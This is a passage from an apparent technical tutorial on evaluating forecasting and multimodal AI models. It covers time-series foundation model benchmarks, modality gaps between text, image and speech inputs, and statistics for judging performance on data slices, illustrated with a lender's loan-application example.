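DLinear gained much more from the covariate, but the two models ended up almost level. Chronos-2 had the lower average percentage error, 5.88% against 6.07%, while DLinear's mean squared error was 25% lower. Squared error penalizes large misses more heavily, and Chronos-2's forecasts were too low and too late around the highest peak, so someone issuing flood warnings would probably prefer DLinear.

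The comparison was also uneven because DLinear had trained on earlier data from this river and the researchers had tuned how much history it used, while Chronos-2 was forecasting zero-shot. The test covered about 38 days on one river. The MASE values are high partly because they use m = 1, which compares errors up to 14 hours ahead with the typical change in a single hour.

A second test rules out the possibility that the river's signal was simply too weak for Chronos-2. The researchers gave both models Nvidia's share price from 16 days in the future, presented as a leading covariate. DLinear's MASE fell from 11.29 to 4.29, while Chronos-2's fell only from 10.56 to 9.90.

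Karaouli and colleagues also compared a small model trained from scratch with a foundation model, using two years of one home's daily electricity consumption. The small model, SAMFormer, has fewer than 50,000 parameters and had an average error of 4.28. The foundation model, TimesFM, has about 500 million parameters and had an error of 4.49 after fine-tuning on the same data. They conclude that small specialized models can be the better choice for unusual data. However, they also report an error of 3.78 for another foundation model, TiRex, without training on the home's data and with the same context length and horizon. If the test periods and units were also the same, TiRex was more accurate than both.

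### Where foundation models do well

Foundation models do better when compared with classical methods on ordinary series. LiveHouse-TS, the benchmark that collects forecasts before the outcomes occur, compared eight foundation models with four classical methods over about a month in mid-2026. Wen and colleagues report results for the 10 of its 17 datasets that had no gaps. The table gives the average rank of selected methods among the 12, where lower is better.

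| Method | Rank by point forecast | Rank by probabilistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Sundial | 6.40 | 3.15 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |
| ARIMA (classical) | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Seasonal naive (classical) | 9.00 | 10.00 |

The first column uses root mean squared error (RMSE), and the second uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rewards forecast distributions that are both narrow and close to the outcome. ARIMA is a classical model that predicts from recent values and recent forecast errors.

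Most of the foundation models beat all the classical methods on point forecasts, but Toto-1.0 came last. Toto may have ranked last because RMSE is calculated from the mean of each model's forecast distribution, which a few extreme values can distort. On percentage error, which is calculated from the median, Toto's average rank was 5.05.

These rankings are not a reliable way to choose between foundation models. Chronos-2 ranks first by CRPS on three fixed benchmarks but is near the bottom of the foundation models in these rankings. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to how well models handle changing data. But in four weekly snapshots of the same live benchmark, Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS (a version of the tabular model TabPFN) each ranked first by CRPS at least once, although two of them rank poorly in the monthly table.

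The models also tended to make the same mistakes at the same time. For instance, when the flow of the Potomac River dropped quickly, every forecast Wen and colleagues plotted stayed too high. Agreement between several foundation models is therefore not good evidence that a forecast is right.

Michael and colleagues tested six foundation models on three series: vehicle counts at a Romanian intersection, Poland's electricity load and the price of a US stock market fund. The first two were recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in pretraining. In forecasts of electricity load 12 hours ahead, Chronos-2, TiRex and Sundial had average percentage errors of about 3.9%, compared with 14% for ARIMA and 13% for the average of recent values. In forecasts of the fund's price one day ahead, the foundation models had no advantage. TiRex's error was 0.80%, compared with 0.79% for a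 random walk with drift, which is close to the naive forecast.

The electricity result probably overstates the benefit, because the study had no seasonal-naive baseline. Electricity use follows strong daily and weekly patterns, so repeating last week's values might have done much better than either classical method. The study also included PatchTST, a neural network trained on the target data, but used a deliberately small version with little training data, so its poor results don't show that foundation models beat a well-trained specialist model.

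### Checking forecast intervals

The lender may care less about the most likely number of applications than about the range it should prepare for. Many forecasting models provide this range as an interval. An 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the forecast distribution, so if the model is calibrated, 20% of the actual values should fall outside it.

Michael and colleagues measured how far each model was from this target:

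interval coverage error = |share of values outside the interval − 0.20|

On the traffic series, TimesFM was almost perfectly calibrated 10 seconds ahead. At 1,800 seconds, only 7% of the actual values fell inside its 80% prediction interval, a coverage error of 0.73. Moirai-2.0's interval contained 24%, an error of 0.56.

Chronos-2 and TiRex had errors below 0.06 at the same horizon, and Toto had an error of 0.07, so the series itself was not the cause. But these figures come from only two tests, which cover one hour of traffic in total, and another hour could give quite different results. No more tests fit because the recording is 7,478 seconds long, and under the study's rules each test needed 4,500 seconds and started 1,800 seconds after the previous one.

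The formula's absolute value can also hide the direction of an error. A coverage error of 0.10 could mean that 30% of values were outside the interval or that only 10% were, and the lender would be understaffed in the first case and overstaffed in the second. It is better to report the share of values outside the interval, along with the interval's average width, because a model can have good coverage with intervals too wide to be useful.

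Coverage and CRPS can rank models differently. On the Polish electricity data, Sundial's coverage error was about 0.45, so roughly 65% of the values fell outside its intervals, while Chronos-2's error fell to 0.04 with a long context. LiveHouse-TS ranked Sundial well above Chronos-2 by CRPS. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because LiveHouse-TS used different data and CRPS accounts for the width of a forecast as well as its misses.

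The lender can check coverage on its own history by forecasting from many past dates and counting how many outcomes fall outside the intervals, with separate counts for forecasts one day, one week and one month ahead. The number of starting dates matters more than the number of values forecast, because one unexpected surge can put a whole month of values outside the intervals.

### Language models answering questions about time series

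People can also give a general language model a time series, as numbers or as a chart, and ask what happened or what to do next. *TSRBENCH* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 4,125 questions from 14 domains. The 15 types of question range from recognizing a trend to choosing a trading rule. Forecasting questions are multiple choice, so the model picks a continuation instead of producing one. GPT-5 did best, with the following accuracy on selected tasks.

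| Task | Numbers as text | Line chart | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing patterns | 75.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% |
| Judging noise | 62.1% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| Finding causal relations | 55.3% | 37.0% | 50.3% |
| Calculating with the values | 72.2% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Forecasting | 37.8% | 38.8% | 37.8% |
| All 15 tasks | 55.5% | 52.4% | 55.6% |

Charts helped with questions about overall shape, and numbers helped when the answer depended on exact values. The models that Yu and colleagues tested with both formats got quite different questions right with each, but giving them both together raised overall accuracy very little.

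Larger models did better on most types of question but not on prediction. Among the text models, the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.89 for perception and −0.24 for prediction. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 46.7% of the forecasting questions right, compared with GPT-5's 37.8%. Overall scores were low partly because GPT-5 ran with low reasoning effort. High effort raised the accuracy of its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, from 46.9% to 54.1%.

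A general benchmark may not cover the lender's kind of data. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent*, Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model writes exam questions from a dataset the user supplies. The model writes each question template as a short program that computes the correct answer, and other language models check the result. Each accepted template costs about $0.09. Exams on heart recordings, other hospital signals, share prices and weather had 857 questions in total, which the tested models mostly received as images. GPT-5 averaged 51.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

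The system discards any template on which weaker models beat stronger ones. This removes faulty questions, but it could also remove questions that reveal real weaknesses in the stronger models. Some of the exams are also small. The weather exam has 95 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points.

The wording of questions written by a language model can also reveal the answer. *MMTS-BENCH* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by asking its questions without the time series. Guessing would give 37.5% on its mix of question types, but accuracy was about 57% on questions written with a single prompt. Writing the questions in stages reduced this to 44%, and expert review to 35%. The same check is worth running on any exam generated from one's own data.

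The finished benchmark has 2,424 questions about synthetic and real series. Models did worse on questions about part of a series than on questions about the whole. Yin and colleagues also found that combining numbers with charts improved performance substantially, contrary to the result from Yu and colleagues. The two benchmarks used different questions and models, so the lender would have to try both formats on its own questions.

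All the language models in these three benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to newer ones. Access to code could also make a large difference, since a short program can find the highest of 1,000 values exactly. Yu and colleagues tested a more limited aid by adding precomputed statistics, such as averages, trends and outliers, to the prompt. This raised overall accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, although GPT-5 gained 14 points on questions that require applying stated rules to a series. Gwiazda and colleagues leave tests of models that write and run their own code to future work. If the lender's staff will use a language model with code tools, the test should include the same tools.

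## Giving the same content as text, image or speech

GPT-5 answered some time-series questions better from a chart and others better from the numbers. The format can also affect how well a model handles ordinary writing. A loan applicant might type her income into the lender's form, photograph a payslip or give the figures over the phone. A multimodal model, which accepts several modalities, should reach the same conclusion each time, but often it doesn't. Researchers call the difference in accuracy between two modalities on the same content the modality gap.

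### The paired test

To measure the gap, an evaluator gives the model every question in both forms, changes nothing else, and compares the answers question by question. Suppose the lender has 500 questions about payslips, and its model gets 450 right from typed text and 400 from images.

| | Right as image | Wrong as image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right as text | 390 | 60 | 450 |
| Wrong as text | 10 | 40 | 50 |
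| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The gap is 10 points. The result was the same in both forms on 430 questions, so the comparison depends on the 70 discordant questions, which the model answered correctly in only one form. If modality made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be right only as text or only in the other form, and about 35 would be right only as text. The standard deviation of that number is √70 / 2, or about 4.2, so the actual 60 is about 6 standard deviations above the expected 35.

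McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses the square of this distance. If b questions are right only as text and c only as images,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 10)² / (60 + 10) ≈ 35.7

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and one above 35.7 about twice in a billion. An evaluator who treated the paired answers as coming from two separate sets of questions would get only about 19.6, because some of the difference could then come from one set being harder.

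The table can also show changes that cancel out. If a model answered 40 questions correctly only as text and another 40 correctly only as images, the gap would be zero even though 80 results had changed. Some of these changes may be random, since many models give different answers when run twice on the same input. Running the text version twice shows how many random changes to expect.

### How images and sound become tokens

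A multimodal system has to convert an image or a recording into tokens before its language model can process it. An image encoder typically divides the picture into small patches and converts them into visual tokens. Speech models usually have three stages, according to *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). An encoder turns the sound into acoustic features, a small adapter converts these into input the language model can use, and the language model produces the answer.

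Suppose a photographed payslip shows a salary of $3,800 and several deductions, and a model is asked how much the applicant takes home. The model can fail at reading, if the encoder's output no longer distinguishes 3,800 from 3,300. It can fail at alignment, if the visual tokens contain the right digits but the language model can't use them as it would use typed ones. Or it can fail at reasoning, if it reads every figure correctly but guesses the take-home pay without doing the subtraction. The wrong answer may look the same in all three cases, so additional tests are needed to tell them apart.

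### Replacing words with pictures

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) takes questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and replaces individual words for concrete things, such as playing cards or a gas tank, with pictures generated by Gemini. The rest of the wording stays the same. The benchmark has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

All 42 models did worse with the pictures. The gap ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini-3-Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B, and averaged 19.6. Reasoning models had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others. Among nine models examined more closely, the average gap grew from 13.5 points with one picture to around 20 with more than one.

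A picture uses more tokens than the word it replaces, so the longer input might have caused the drop. To check, the researchers restored the words and added blank white images of the same size. They also replaced each word with an image of the word itself, which requires reading but not recognizing an object. The table shows accuracy for five of the nine models.

| Model | Text | Text and blank images | Images of words | Pictures of things |
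|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.3% | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 93.8% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0% | 70.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

Blank images changed accuracy by no more than 1 point for any of the nine models, so input length is not the main cause of the gap. For seven of the models, most of the gap between text and pictures appeared only when they had to recognize things. For LLaVA-OV-7B and another small model, almost all of it appeared as soon as the words were shown as images. The results for images of words are more relevant to a lender whose applicants photograph documents.

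Pictures are not exact equivalents of words. When two people chose the meaning of each of 213 pictures from four options, they were right 92% and 89% of the time. At that rate, if mistakes were independent, all the pictures in a typical question would be clear less than two-thirds of the time. But these people did not see the rest of the question, and seeing it would have helped. The best models also lost only 4 to 6 points, so unclear pictures can't explain most of the larger gaps.

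The choice of questions also affects the size of the gap. Hua and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini-2.0-Flash answered correctly as text but incorrectly with the replaceable words deleted. This selects questions in which those words matter, so the gap on ordinary questions is probably smaller. When they repeated the selection with GPT-5-mini, the order of nine models stayed the same, but Gemini-3-Flash's gap rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 8.1. Claude was also more accurate than Gemini-3-Flash on the original picture questions, 92.6% to 88.4%, which would normally matter more to a user than which model had the smaller gap.

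### Turning the whole question into an image

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares models' accuracy on questions given as text with their accuracy on the same questions rendered entirely as images. Of its 1,500 questions, 1,000 also come with a separate picture, such as a diagram, which the model receives in both conditions. When the questions were rendered as images, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points, from 81.9% to 80.3%, and GPT-5.2's fell by 11.7, from 69.5% to 57.8%. Model size predicted the drop poorly among the more than 30 models tested. InternVL3.5-241B-A28B, with 241 billion parameters, lost 13.7 points, while MiMo-VL-7B-RL, with about 7 billion, lost 0.3.

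GPT-5.2's drop amounts to about 176 questions. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because McNemar's statistic would be about 20 even if all 1,500 results had been discordant (right in one format and wrong in the other). Gemini's drop amounts to 24 questions, which is significant at the 5% level only if fewer than about 150 results were discordant. Checking this requires Gemini's result on each question in both formats.

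The drop for GPT-5.2 also depends on the test. On the 500 questions without a separate picture, which come from MMLU, its accuracy fell from 83.2% to 70.2%. But in *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 92.3% to 90.9%. The text scores also differ by 9 points, so the choice of questions or the model's settings probably explain some of the disagreement. A published gap may therefore not apply to the same model in the lender's own set-up.

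### Models that can read the question but skip the working

Sun and colleagues tested seven models on seven benchmarks to find out why the gap arises. The largest gaps were on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Besides the text and image versions, they ran a two-pass version in which the model first copied out the text in the image, then solved the problem from its copy.

| Model | Text | Image | Own copy of the text |
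|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |

Qwen3-VL-8B could evidently read the problems, because it solved them from its own transcription. But it wrote much less when given images, averaging 32 characters per response compared with 618 for text, which leaves little room to work through a calculation. The two-pass method isn't a safe default, since it made GPT-5.2 much worse.

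The researchers also classified 4,195 wrong answers. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors on text and 16.7% on images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. They concluded that images leave a model's knowledge and logic intact, but the shares alone don't show this. If a model makes twice as many errors, an unchanged share means twice as many factual errors. The short responses and the success of the two-pass method are better evidence that the models were skipping intermediate steps.

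### Speech against text

*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares how four open models answered the same questions given as text and as synthetic speech. All four did worse with speech. On 1,000 reasoning questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 correctly only when they were given as text and 107 correctly only when they were given as speech. McNemar's statistic for these counts is 126² / 340, or about 46.7, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

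Most of the gap came from one of the four question types, which requires the model to follow a chain of statements about who is lying. Accuracy on these questions fell from 89.6% to 52.0%. The questions have two possible answers, so 52% is close to chance, and lucky guesses probably account for some of the 107 questions that the model got right only as speech. Accuracy on navigation questions was 58.0% in both forms, but this doesn't show that speech does no harm there, because accuracy so close to chance has little room to fall. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* reported a similar problem in 2025, with smaller models scoring close to chance on prompts that included the answer options.

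Hsu and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of speech and text. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the representations became similar in the middle layers, but the models' preference for the correct answer diverged between speech and text in the last few layers. In Qwen2-Audio, which lost 43 points on a spoken version of MMLU, the representations never became clearly similar. This suggests that Qwen2-Audio fails to align speech with text, while the other two models align them but fail later, although similarity between representations can't prove what caused the wrong answers.

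Larger figures for the speech gap often come from comparing different models. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5 solved 74.8% of competition maths problems as text, while OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime solved 6.1%. They used McNemar's test, which can show that the two systems differ but not that speech is the reason, and they acknowledge that their study can't isolate the effect of modality. GPT-4o, an older text model, solved only 10.4% of the same problems, so much of the gap may be due to differences in model strength. A system that used GPT-5 for reasoning and other programs for speech input and output solved 59.1%.

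Live conversation may add its own difficulties. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) compares speech systems with Qwen3-8B, the text model that two of them are built on. In a task where pairs of models exchanged reasons before deciding, Qwen3-8B disclosed 74% of its reasons, while the speech systems disclosed 34% to 47%.

### What else changes with the modality

Turning text into an image involves choosing a font and a resolution, and these can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font alone could shift accuracy by up to 47 points, and that a handwriting font lowered it the most. Most models still performed well at half the original resolution, but their performance fell quickly below that. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 3.1 points overall, but it lost 7.7 with very small type, 9.2 with a brush-style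 font, and almost nothing with large, clear type.

Real documents can produce different results from rendered text. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 77.3% from page images and 51.9% from text. On questions about Wikipedia articles, it scored 71.7% from screenshots and 97.5% from text. The paper images included only the relevant pages, so the first comparison is fair only if the text version was equally short. The lender's test data should already include photographed payslips, so the lender only needs to add carefully typed copies for the text condition.

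The placement of the instructions also affects scores. Qwen2.5-32B-VL solved 94.9% of the GSM8K problems when the instructions and the problem were both in the image, but 4.5% when only the instructions were typed. Failure to read the problem can't explain this gap. Some models also scored exactly 0% on a multiple-choice test when the prompt told them to copy the text and answer in one pass. Guessing would score higher, so the scoring program may have failed to find answers in the expected format. Evaluators should read a sample of the responses before attributing a gap to modality.

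A speech recording may be unclear. The usual check is to run speech recognition on it and count the wrong words. Hsu and colleagues found error rates of 4.7% and 3.3% in samples from their two benchmarks. In one of their set-ups, 178 questions were answered correctly only when given as text, and 123 of these had correct transcripts, so unclear audio was probably not the main cause. *Do What I Say* (2026), a study of spoken instructions, also attributes its performance drop to the models, but its recordings had an error rate of 12.7%, which seems too high to rule out the audio as a cause.

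A transcript can remove useful content, such as emphasis or tone of voice. On 2,420 questions where such cues can matter, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with text alone, although part of that difference came from how it formatted its answers. These questions measure what a transcript loses, so they don't belong in a test that presents identical content in different forms.

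Converting the input to text before the model receives it can help, but only if the conversion is good. Liu and colleagues measured Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's accuracy at 59.1% from text and 52.3% from images. Converting the images with PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a modern text-recognition program, raised accuracy to 56.0%, while Tesseract, an older one, lowered it to 33.2%. The remaining 3-point gap between PaddleOCR and the original text could come from PaddleOCR's own mistakes, so it isn't clear evidence of a problem beyond reading the text in the images.

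### What successful repairs show about the cause

Sun and colleagues closed most of the gap between text and image accuracy by training models on their own reasoning. They had Qwen3-VL-8B solve maths problems as text, kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, and trained the model to write the same solutions when given the problems as images. Accuracy on images of new GSM8K problems rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, and accuracy on text rose slightly, from 93.6% to 94.1%.

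The image encoder stayed fixed during this training, so its output must already have contained almost all the information needed to solve the problems. This is strong evidence against a reading failure. But it doesn't prove that the fault was in the language model, because training only the encoder also raised accuracy, to 85.3%. Apparently, adjusting either part could make the model write out its working.

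The training also helped on other tests, but the reason is less clear. InternVL3-8B's accuracy on images of MMLU questions rose from 33.9% to 68.0% after it trained on maths problems. Without this training, the model already scored 69.1% when the instructions were typed, so it may mainly have learned to follow instructions inside an image.

For speech, Wang and colleagues kept the audio encoder and adapter fixed and rewarded the language model for correct answers and for reasoning about speech as it did about text. Average accuracy on two spoken tests rose from 63.2% to 79.8% for a version of Phi-4-Multimodal and from 71.3% to 76.8% for Qwen2.5-Omni. They report that Phi-4 recovered 100.45% of its text performance, but this figure compares the trained model's accuracy on speech with that of the original text model. The trained model scored 83.8% on text, still 4 points higher than on speech.

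More training doesn't always narrow the gap. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026), fine-tuning a model to judge translations raised its agreement score from 32.0 to 40.1 with speech and from 40.4 to 47.1 with text, so most of the gap remained. Hua and colleagues found that extra text-only training widened Qwen2-VL-7B's gap from 23.2 to 26.8 points, while training on the same examples with some words replaced by pictures reduced it to 16.7. Asking models to reason step by step did not reliably reduce the gap on these questions, which fits the earlier evidence that their main difficulty was recognizing the pictures.

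Before paying for any training, the lender can look for the cause by giving the model a few hundred payslips as photographs, as careful typed copies and as the model's own transcriptions. If the transcriptions contain the wrong figures, the lender needs clearer photographs or a better way to read them. If the transcriptions and the answers based on them are correct but the answers from the photographs are wrong, the lender can try asking the model to write out its working, or keep the two-pass method.

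## Measuring performance on slices chosen in advance

Besides dividing its test cases by the form of the payslip, the lender can separately score self-employed applicants, applicants from a new region or older applicants. It should write down the slices, the metric and the lowest acceptable score before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, the team could drop a slice on which the model did badly, or set the required score just below what the model achieved.

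### Choosing the slices

Candidate slices come from the intended use, past errors, data sources and legally protected groups. The lender's list might begin like this.

| Slice | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Self-employed applicants | The lender expects many more of them |
| Photographed payslips | Staff have often had to correct the figures |
| Applications from the second region | A different office keeps the records |
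| Applicants over 60 | The law may forbid treating them worse |
| Self-employed applicants with photographed payslips | Two weaknesses may combine |

The last row is an intersection of two slices, like the darker-skinned women in the face-classification audit. Five attributes with four values each give 20 single-attribute slices, 160 intersections of two and 640 of three. Even if 10,000 test cases were spread evenly, each three-way intersection would have only about 156. The lender should therefore name the few intersections it has a reason to worry about and leave the rest to an automatic search.

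### What a small slice can show

Suppose the lender requires 80% accuracy on every slice, and the model gets 34 of 40 right on the last one in the table. That is 85%, but another 40 applicants could easily give a different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of true accuracies that fit the result:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.85 and n = 40, the Wilson interval runs from about 71% to 93%. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If the model got all 40 cases right, the textbook interval would run from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 91% to 100%.

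Since 80% lies inside the interval, the slice has neither passed nor failed, and the lender needs more cases. For an interval of about plus or minus 5 points, it needs

n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196

Halving the width again would take four times as many. If the slice makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample would need 9,800 applications to include 196 from the slice. Sampling the slice separately takes fewer applications, and the slice can then be given its natural weight in the overall average.

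Showing that a serious failure is rare takes a large sample, even when the model passes every test case. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing no failures in 300 cases therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. When there are no failures, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

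This bound holds only if the cases are independent. If the 300 cases are ten applications from each of 30 customers, and the model always treats a customer the same way, the lender has effectively tested 30 cases and the bound is about 10%. Similarly, running a language model five times on 40 questions doesn't produce 200 independent cases.

### False alarms among many slices

If the lender tests 100 slices that are all sound, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about five false alarms. The lowest score can also be far below the slice's true accuracy. If the true accuracy is 85% on every slice and each slice has 40 cases, the lowest of the 100 scores will typically be around 70%.

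The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each slice is tested at 0.05% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real problems. In a slice of 40, the uncorrected test for accuracy below 85% raises an alarm at 11 or more errors, and the corrected test at 15 or more. If a slice's true accuracy is 70%, the uncorrected test detects the problem about 69% of the time and the corrected test about 19%.

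The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags. The lender sorts its p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no more than its rank times 0.0005 (5% divided by 100 slices). It then flags the slice with that p-value and all those before it. If the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.0019 and 0.03, and the others are much larger, this procedure flags four slices and Bonferroni flags two.

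A confirmation set is often the best safeguard. The lender sets aside part of its test data, uses the rest to find suspicious slices, and retests only those slices on the reserved part. With eight slices to retest, the Bonferroni correction requires a significance level of 0.6% rather than 0.05%. The fresh cases also give a fairer estimate of how badly the model performs on each slice, since a slice that looked worst partly through bad luck will probably look better on the retest.

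### Pooling estimates across slices

Small slices can also borrow information from the others. A simple version, called shrinkage, moves each slice's score towards the overall average:

pooled estimate = w × slice score + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between slices, and s is the sampling error of the slice's own score. If the average is 85%, τ is 5 points, and a slice of 40 cases scores 70%, then s is about 5.6 points, w is 0.44, and the pooled estimate is 78%. With 400 cases, w would be 0.89 and the estimate 72%.

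Medical statisticians have the same problem when they ask whether a drug works equally well in every group of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) considers trials with roughly 10 to 30 subgroups chosen in advance. It distinguishes one-way models, which handle one attribute at a time, from global models, which estimate all the subgroups together. It cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that shrinkage can predict results better than standard estimates.

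*Model-based metrics* (2021) found that pooling often gave small groups much narrower intervals and more accurate estimates. But pooling also makes the estimates correlated, so an unlucky sample from one group can affect another group's score. It also makes an exceptionally weak slice look better than it is. If the slice above really has an accuracy of 70%, the pooled 78% understates its shortfall from the average by more than half. The lender should report the raw score and the number of cases next to the pooled estimate.

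### Metrics that mislead between slices

A model can have a perfect ROC AUC on a slice and still lead to bad decisions there. Suppose the lender approves only applicants who score above 0.7. Among salaried applicants, those who will repay score above 0.8 and the others below 0.6. Among the self-employed, those who will repay score between 0.5 and 0.6 and the others below 0.4. The AUC is 1 in both slices because, within each, the model scores everyone who will repay above everyone who won't. But the lender rejects every self-employed applicant. Comparing the slices' error rates at the 0.7 threshold would reveal the problem.

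Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, has a different weakness because it depends on how common the outcome is. A model might flag 80% of future defaulters and 10% of repayers in every slice. Among 1,000 borrowers of whom 20% default, it would flag 160 defaulters and 80 repayers, a precision of 67%. If only 2% default, it would flag 16 defaulters and 98 repayers, a precision of 14%. The model separates the two classes equally well in both slices, but the low precision still matters to the people the model wrongly flags, so the lender should report precision alongside the two error rates.

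Log-loss also varies with class frequency. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns over $50,000. Its log-loss was 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, which they treat as a possible sign of discrimination. But about 31% of the men and 11% of the women in that dataset earn over $50,000. Giving every man a 31% chance and every woman an 11% chance would produce a log-loss of 0.62 for men and 0.34 for women. The model reduced this loss by roughly a third for both groups, so most of the gap is probably because men's incomes are harder to predict.

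### Searching recorded attributes automatically

People can't name every important combination in advance, but programs can search the columns the lender has recorded. They first divide numeric columns into ranges, such as ages 20 to 29. They then score slices defined by one attribute, combine these into pairs, and so on.

Slice Finder, the tool by Chung and colleagues, compares the losses in a slice with those in the rest of the data, using a significance test and an effect size:

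effect size = √2 × (mean loss in slice − mean loss elsewhere) / √(variance in slice + variance elsewhere)

By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The program reports slices that pass both tests, giving priority to those with fewer conditions and more cases. Because the number of slices to be tested isn't known in advance, the program controls false alarms with alpha-investing, in which each test uses up some of the permitted error and each discovery restores some.

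Once Slice Finder reports a slice, it doesn't look inside it for a worse one. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this can hide the most interesting slices. Their program gives each slice a score instead:

score = α × (slice error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / n_S − 1)

where n is the number of cases in the data, n_S is the number in the slice, and α sets the importance of errors relative to size. They call α = 0.5 balanced and list it as the default, but at that setting no slice can score above 0, because no slice can contain more than all the errors. Their main experiments used 0.95.

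SliceLine saves time by pruning, or skipping slices that can't qualify. Adding a condition can only remove cases, so a combination never has more cases or more errors than the slices it comes from. If a slice is too small, so is every combination within it. SliceLine also skips all combinations within a slice if even the best possible one couldn't score above 0, or above the best slices found so far. Unlike a search that stops early, pruning doesn't miss any top-scoring slice among the combinations it covers.

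On an advertising dataset with 192 million rows, only 209 of about 76 million attribute values met the minimum size. A cluster of computers searched combinations of up to six attributes in under 45 minutes.

### A search by hand

Suppose the lender has 1,000 test cases with 100 errors and has recorded each applicant's employment and type of document. It sets α to 0.95 and the minimum size to 50. For the self-employed, who have 40 errors in 200 cases, the score is

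0.95 × (20% / 10% − 1) − 0.05 × (1,000 / 200 − 1) = 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75

The table gives all the slices that the search examines.

| Slice | Cases | Errors | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 200 | 40 | 20.0% | 0.75 |
| Photograph | 300 | 51 | 17.0% | 0.55 |
| Salaried | 700 | 50 | 7.1% | −0.29 |
| PDF | 700 | 49 | 7.0% | −0.31 |
| Retired | 60 | 3 | 5.0% | −1.26 |
| Student | 40 | 7 | 17.5% | Too small |
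| Self-employed, photograph | 80 | 32 | 40.0% | 2.28 |
| Salaried, photograph | 190 | 16 | 8.4% | −0.36 |
| Salaried, PDF | 510 | 34 | 6.7% | −0.36 |
| Self-employed, PDF | 120 | 8 | 6.7% | −0.68 |

The search drops students because there are only 40. It drops retired applicants because any group of at least 50 of them has at most 3 errors, so its error rate is at most 6%, which is below the average. It keeps salaried applicants despite their low error rate because their 50 errors could all be in one small group.

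The worst slice is self-employed applicants who sent photographs. Self-employed applicants who sent PDFs have a lower error rate than average, so a lender that looked only at employment would have misjudged the problem. Slice Finder could make the same mistake, depending on its effect-size threshold. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the effect sizes are 0.37 for the self-employed, 0.31 for photographs and 0.83 for the combination. With a threshold of 0.3, Slice Finder would report the first two slices and never examine the combination. It would find the combination with a threshold of 0.4, because neither of the broader slices would qualify.

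### Finding which attribute is responsible

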